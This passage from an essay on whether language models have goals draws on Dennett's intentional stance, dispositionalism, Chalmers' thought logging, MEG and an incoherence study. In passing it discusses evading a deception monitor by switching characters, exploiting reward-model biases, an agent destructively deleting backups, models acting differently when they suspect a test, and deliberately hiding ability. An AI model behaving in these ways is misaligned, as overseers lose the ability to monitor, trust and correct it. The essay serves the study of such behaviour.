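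Marks and colleagues also describe hypothetical cases in which a network has an aim that none of its characters has. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users talking. The model might learn to switch to whichever character holds a given user's attention, such as a sympathetic friend for one and a provocateur for another. None of the characters would need to care about keeping anyone talking, and the aim would lie in the mechanism that selects them. Or suppose a model must appear ignorant of the 2024 Olympics. It could play a knowledgeable character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, no character is lying, so an investigator monitoring a deception vector might find nothing.

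Some networks certainly have goals without having characters. The agents that learned to reach cheese or push boxes were never trained on stories, and their goals came from reinforcement learning alone. Marks and colleagues make the same point about programs that learned chess and Go through self-play. They expect that much heavier reinforcement learning could give language models more goals of this sort, but they did not see their character-based account weaken in 2025, when such training grew substantially. They are unsure how complete the account is. In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critic accepts that human concepts such as "helpful" correspond to real characters a model can adopt, but considers the theory an incomplete guide to present and future systems.

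An experiment by Marks and colleagues bears on the question but doesn't settle it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's task, with heads for a simple probability problem and tails for helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, so the model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, it gave substantially higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the version from before post-training typically gave the two outcomes close to equal probability.

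The preference therefore operates where the Assistant isn't speaking. The Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own that happen to match the Assistant's. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by suppressing the Assistant direction only while the model completes the user's message. If the coin became fair, the preference would seem to come from the Assistant character even when the model is writing the user's words. If the coin still favoured heads, researchers would have to look for the preference outside that direction.

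## Goals as dispositions of the whole system

Suppose researchers suppress the Assistant direction, the coin still comes up heads, and no other direction they try makes any difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still favour the harmless task, because it would still write whatever leads to that task. Some philosophers think a preference or goal is never more than a pattern like this in what a whole system does and would do in other circumstances. The system's parts produce the pattern together, but none of them contains the goal, just as a football team's habit of attacking down the left isn't located in any single player.

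### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three strategies for predicting what something will do. With the physical stance, we work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. With the design stance, we assume it works as its designer intended, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. With the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

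Dennett imagines a contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. Both overhear a woman on the telephone ask a caller who is coming home early with his boss to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating everything that happens on the way, including a near collision at a junction, so the human's success without those calculations looks like magic to him.

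Dennett claims that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if we can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively in this way. It has a particular belief if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief, and the same would apply to its goals.

The intentional stance often lets us predict things about people, animals and chess computers that we have no other practical way of predicting. Dennett uses this to answer the objection that his view makes everything a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett replies that we already knew this and invented the beliefs to fit.

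He also denies that beliefs depend only on the observer. Martians might predict every finger movement of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But if they didn't notice that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, they would miss a real pattern in the world. Similarly, a flattering model could please the same user with thousands of different replies. An investigator who knew every activation behind one reply, but not that the others would also have pleased the user, would miss the same kind of pattern.

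Dennett separates the pattern in behaviour from the further claim that a pattern of roughly the same shape inside the brain produces it. He considers the behavioural pattern beyond doubt and the inner one a hypothesis that could be false. He expects some version of the hypothesis to be right, because a finite brain that copes with an enormous variety of situations probably needs a compact way of building representations out of parts. Human language is the only model we have of such a system. On Dennett's account, then, a goal may well have an inner counterpart, but failing to find one would not show that the system lacks the goal.

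### Profiles of dispositions or stored representations

Schwitzgebel (2013), in *A dispositional approach to attitudes*, gives a related account of attitudes in general, including desires. He argues that having an attitude is mainly a matter of having dispositions that match, closely enough, the stereotype people associate with it. These include dispositions to feel and think in certain ways as well as to act. Someone who wants to please her boss tends to agree with him, feels uneasy when he frowns, and is quick to interpret his silence as criticism. For a language model we can leave feelings aside, but what it notices and infers would still count.

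The main rival is representationalism, on which a person has an attitude when a representation with the right content plays the right causal role in her thinking. Jerry Fodor was its best-known defender. In the version Dennett discusses, each belief corresponds to an inner state with parts that match the words of a sentence, so thinking resembles the manipulation of symbols in a computer. *Against dispositionalism* gives a more recent version, which defines beliefs as relations to structured mental representations. Such a relation counts as a belief because of how it is acquired, stored and changed. A similar account of goals would require a network to have a structured representation such as "the user is pleased" and to treat it in the way characteristic of wanting.

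In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore discuss a position they describe as holding that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although we can't do without talking about them. They take this from Dennett's later work. It is more sceptical than his position in *True Believers*, where he calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon.

Schwitzgebel raises three problems for representationalism in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023). The first is specifying which representation caused an action. A man who goes to the fridge for milk might have stored "there is milk in the fridge", "there is a drink in the kitchen" and many other near-duplicates, and it is unclear which one moved him. The second is tacit belief. The man also believes that the fridge contains fewer than 900 cartons, but he has probably never stored that thought.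 The third is that beliefs can change gradually, whereas a stored representation seems to be either present or absent.

Feature dictionaries raise the problem of causal specification in a practical form. One "San Francisco" feature became eleven in a larger dictionary, so which feature counts as the model's concept of the city depends on the dictionary's size. Gradual change also matters for goals. The public Llama copy of the model trained to please reward models gave their preferences hardly any special weight. It seems wrong to say either that the copy aims to please reward models or that it doesn't. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, argues that a dispositional account handles such in-between cases particularly well, because a profile can partially match a stereotype.

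In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he writes that he would abandon his view if scientists could one day point to the particular structure that everyone with a certain belief has. Until then, he thinks it is premature to commit to any theory of how the mind is built. Interpretability researchers are better placed than neuroscientists to find such a structure, because they can record and change every number in a network.

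### Attitudes towards propositions

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that researchers should look for more than active concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers therefore need to know which proposition the system represents, and also its attitude to that proposition, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that aims to cause one.

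He proposes a long-term project of thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Ideally the log would also record which attitudes led to which others, and the mechanisms behind them.

Sparse autoencoders fall well short of this. They mostly identify concepts, and researchers would still have to work out how the model combines "Australia" and "hot" into the claim that Australia is hot. Chalmers cites a partial solution by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together the probes could show that a character called Greg lives in Italy. But such probes recover what a model takes to be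 true, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals.

He makes a similar point about the "sycophancy" feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. A model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so sycophancy looks more like a disposition or a character trait than a concept. The feature might reflect an explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the published results don't establish that. Similarly, it is unclear from the feature for reward-model biases whether the model believes that reward models like chocolate or wants them to give its recipe a high score.

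Chalmers's proposal is partly compatible with the dispositional view. He does not assume that attitudes are stored sentences, and he thinks we could correctly ascribe attitudes to a neural network that isn't built around them. He grants that a thermostat has a goal, in a generalised sense that doesn't require a mind. He also endorses the principle that, roughly, a system wants an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Investigators applying this principle have to find out how the system would act, so if they found a representation of "the user is pleased" inside a network, they would still need evidence of the network's dispositions before calling the representation a goal.

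### A test that changes the consequences

Two groups have mathematically formalised the idea of a goal as a pattern of behaviour, without requiring any knowledge of what is inside the system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose differently if its actions had different consequences. A company that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

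Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise ends up in the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, its chance is 0.30. The table shows how the best choice changes when an experimenter alters the ice or the cheese.

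| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

Unlike a mouse that only has a habit of going right, a mouse that wants the cheese will switch to the left after either change, as long as it can learn about the change, for instance over repeated trials.

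A further experiment can distinguish ends from means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. If it still adapts to reach the right-hand square, it values the square itself. Investigators could similarly test a model that praises poems to get high ratings by telling it that the rating is already final and seeing whether it still adjusts its praise to the reader's taste.

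Under this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most networks trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because these no longer adapt once their weights are frozen. On this account, much of the maze-solving network's pursuit of cheese would come from its training and not from the finished network. A chat model's weights are frozen too, but it can act differently when its prompt describes a change, so it could qualify as an agent without its training process.

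### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer and requires experiments on the system's surroundings. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues instead calculate how strongly a system's behaviour indicates a goal. They start from Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system to the extent that this helps us predict it.

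Let π be the system's actual behaviour and *U* a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves the supposed goal. MacDermott and colleagues imagine agents that pursue *U* with every possible level of competence and behave as randomly as possible in all other respects. When there is only one decision *d* to make in a situation *s*, these agents choose with probabilities

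$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

where a β of 0 means choosing at random and a very large β means almost always making the best choice. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better the most accurate of these agents predicts the system than random guessing does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

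Here *n* is the number of options. With several decisions, the terms are added up.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The agent that best matches the mouse has β = log 2, so it moves towards the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Its predictions have an average log-probability of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Dennett's lectern also scores 0, because it has only one option and so leaves nothing to predict.

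The score depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator includes. Suppose an obedient robot goes left or right as instructed, and the two instructions are equally common. If the investigator looks only at where the robot ends up, no preference for either side predicts its movements, and it scores 0. If the outcome also includes the instruction, the goal of ending up where the user asked predicts every movement, and the robot scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that a low score may therefore mean only that nobody measured the right thing. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text is uninformative, because any system that always gives the same output could be described as aiming at that output. An investigator would have to choose something that the text affects, such as the user's rating.

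MEG also does not distinguish ends from means. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it scores at least as high for a goal about tomorrow as for its real goal about next week. This helps investigators detect long-term aims, because evidence of them should appear early. But investigators would still need an experiment like the one on the mouse's position to tell which aim is the ultimate one.

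### One goal with several causes

Under these definitions, two systems can have the same goal without having anything similar inside. Philosophers make the same point about simpler properties. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, distinguishes a disposition, such as a glass's fragility, from its causal basis, the properties that make the glass shatter when struck. Glass and dry pasta are both fragile but have different structures. Paterson (2021), in *Dispositions and Token Identity*, argues that some dispositions are "plurally realised", which makes it hard to identify even one particular thing's disposition with its basis.

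Language models give some support to this idea. The model trained to please reward models had two routes to "chocolate", only one of which started from its concept of what those models like. Chalmers describes a case involving belief, in which researchers edited a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. Even a single fact seems to depend on several parts of the network, and the edit changed only some of them.

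Still, even if a goal can have many causes, a particular goal may not. A network could easily use one compact mechanism for a goal it needs all the time, as the link from the chat format to reward-model biases suggests. Experiments are needed to determine how many causes a goal has, and the number may differ from goal to goal.

### Goals that lie partly in text

Some of the causes of an AI agent's pursuit of a goal can lie outside the network. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce hosting costs. Early on, the agent writes in a file that the backups are the largest expense. Hundreds of steps later, when the beginning of its work no longer fits into its context, it reads the note and deletes the backups. No activation lasted that long, so the file had to preserve the information. The instruction, the note and the trained tendency to act on both contributed to the pursuit of lower costs.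 Without the note, the same network would have left the backups alone.

Tracing such a case with attribution graphs would take a great deal of work. Each graph covers one token and ends at the tokens the model has read, so a graph of the deletion would lead back to the note and stop. An investigator would need more graphs to find out why the agent wrote the note. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that reading a graph takes one to two hours, so tracing a 5,000-token run in full would take at least 5,000 hours. The investigator would therefore have to guess which tokens matter.

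An agent's written reasoning sometimes mentions goals, and Chalmers says that in the best case it could serve as a thought log. But he also cites evidence that models often give false reasons for their answers, and he expects written reasoning to leave out important attitudes. It is more useful as evidence when the goal depends on the text. If an agent can reach a decision only by writing out the steps, investigators can delete or change a step and see whether the decision changes.

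The importance of text also raises the question of what counts as the system. If the notes and instructions belong to it, two copies of one model can have different goals, and a copy can lose a goal when someone deletes a file. This seems right for the aim of reducing hosting costs, which the company can read and withdraw. It doesn't fit the goals that developers worry about most, which would come from training and reappear under many instructions. Developers can test a model for these before release, but they can't test every combination of notes that it will later write.

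### Edits that turn the dial

The most direct objection to the whole-system view is that small edits can often change a model's behaviour broadly. Strengthening a single persona feature made GPT-4o give malicious advice on many subjects. If goals belonged to the system as a whole, we would expect such edits to have weak or inconsistent effects.

A defender can answer that a disposition has a causal basis, and that interfering with the basis changes the disposition. If someone cuts the wire between a thermostat and its boiler, the room gets cold, but the goal of 20 degrees was not in the wire. This reply works well against experiments that only stop a behaviour, but less well against experiments that redirect it. If someone turns the thermostat's dial from 20 to 17, everything else still works and the thermostat now regulates the room to 17 degrees, so the dial does seem to hold the target.

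Dennett's account of representation suggests a further reply. He thinks an internal feature counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating the system's behaviour. The same control device, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. A thermostat dial's position means "17 degrees" only because of the sensor and the boiler. This reply preserves the principle that the goal belongs to the whole system, but it removes much of the practical disagreement. An auditor who found the equivalent of a dial in a language model would have found what she was looking for, wherever philosophers located the goal.

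Editing the cheese channels in the maze-solving network changed which square the network moved towards, but the network still moved competently. Persona steering is harder to classify, because it changes the style and morals of many answers without clearly giving the model a new outcome to pursue.

### What a disposition explains

Another common objection is that citing a disposition explains little about the behavior. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile rules out a few alternatives, such as an exceptionally hard blow, but doesn't explain what happened in the glass. Likewise, saying that a model praised a poem because it tends to please users doesn't explain what happened in the model. It also doesn't show a developer what to repair, since one model might please users because it represents their approval and another because it learned a set of stock phrases.

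Dennett accepts part of this. He says the easy answer to why the intentional stance works on people is that evolution designed us to be rational, while the hard answer would explain how the machinery works, which nobody yet knows. For a language model, the easy answer would be that its training rewarded replies people liked. Chalmers adds that explanations of different kinds can coexist. A complete description of the computation might predict every word of a reply, but it would be too complicated for people to follow and would miss what the reply has in common with others that serve the same goal.

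There is also a problem of circularity, because what a system with a certain goal tends to do depends on its beliefs. A model that wants to please will praise a poem if it believes the user hopes for praise, and criticise it if it believes the user wants criticism. So no list of behaviours defines the goal by itself, and the same is true of the belief, because its effects depend on the goal. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, points out that functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, avoid the circularity by defining all the states at once. He argues that behaviourists can do the same if they refer to the causal bases of dispositions. Their definition would then require the system to have some internal states, whatever they are, that together produce the behaviour. This solves the circularity but brings internal causes back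 into the theory.

Owens (2014) avoids this by denying that each attitude has its own set of dispositions. He argues that in talking about someone's beliefs and desires, we describe her overall profile and do not pick out separate states inside her. If he is right, we should not expect to find one circuit for a model's goal and another for its beliefs about the user, because the distinction belongs to the description. However, interpretability experiments can test this for a particular network. If researchers could change what a model takes the user to want without changing its tendency to satisfy the user, its goal and its beliefs about the user would be separate at least to that extent.

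### Motives that differ only outside the tests

The objection with the most serious consequences for safety is that two motives can produce the same behaviour in every test and different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a model reviews manuscripts by choosing praise or criticism, and in every test the writers of good manuscripts hope for praise while the writers of weak ones ask for blunt criticism. In these tests, a model that always gives writers what they want is also always accurate, so it scores 0.69 on MEG for both the goal of pleasing writers and the goal of accuracy.

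Now suppose that in half of the tests the manuscript is weak but its author hopes for praise, and the model praises it. The model still scores 0.69 for pleasing authors, but its reviews are now accurate only half the time, which is no better than chance, so it scores 0 for accuracy. The two goals get different scores only because the tests include such authors. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that mechanistic methods might avoid it if they could show which outcomes a network is tracking.

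The dispositionalist can reply that the two motives are still different dispositions, because a disposition includes what the system would do in untested situations. A glass in a locked cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The tests don't reveal the difference, but that is a problem with the evidence, not the definition. Investigators can improve the evidence by changing the consequences of the model's actions, as Kenton and colleagues recommend.

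This reply is sound, but it gives investigators a reason to look inside the network. Nobody can run every test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaves well partly because it suspects that a scenario is artificial. A model that can recognise tests may behave differently in the situations that investigators can't stage. If investigators know which internal causes produced the good behaviour, they have some basis for predicting what the model will do when those causes are absent. Someone who accepts the dispositional account of goals can therefore still need interpretability to find out which goal a model has.

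### Wrong goals or no stable goal

All of this assumes that there is a stable pattern to find. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several universities, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts. Bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another:

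$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

The sums run over the questions. An error-incoherence of 0 means every error is consistent, and 1 means all of the error comes from inconsistency.

The table illustrates the measure with an invented four-option question whose correct answer is A. It uses squared distances. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic version but report qualitatively similar results with squared distances.

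| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A in 40% of attempts, and B, C and D in 20% each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Never A, and B, C and D equally often | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half was still much more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

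Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were at least as incoherent as smaller ones, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging many answers reduced variance in proportion to their number, but an agent can't do this after an irreversible action such as deleting a file.

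Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. On the whole-system view, there would then often be no goal to find on long tasks, because no goal would predict the failures well. Dennett likewise thinks that when no interpretation clearly fits someone's behaviour, there may be no fact about exactly what that person believes or wants.

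The evidence for that conclusion is limited because the study measures errors against correct answers, not against goals. A model with a fixed misconception about chemistry has high bias but no wrong goal. A model that deliberately hides its ability could choose at random among the wrong answers, as in the last row of the table, and a third of its error would count as incoherence even though it was pursuing one aim. The researchers believe the training objectives for their tasks were close to what the developers intended. They warn that consistent error could come to dominate as models become more capable if the objective is badly specified. The model trained to exploit reward-model biases was a deliberate example of such a case.

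In the part of their study closest to a question about motives, Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 open-ended safety questions, including one about being disconnected, which it answered differently in nearly every sample. These questions have no correct answer, so the researchers could not define bias and measured only how much the meaning of the answers varied. It varied more on questions that led to longer reasoning. On Schwitzgebel's account, Sonnet 4 would have no settled attitude to being disconnected. A representationalist could object that the model might have a settled attitude that its varied answers fail to express. To find out, an investigator would have to examine its activations across many samples.
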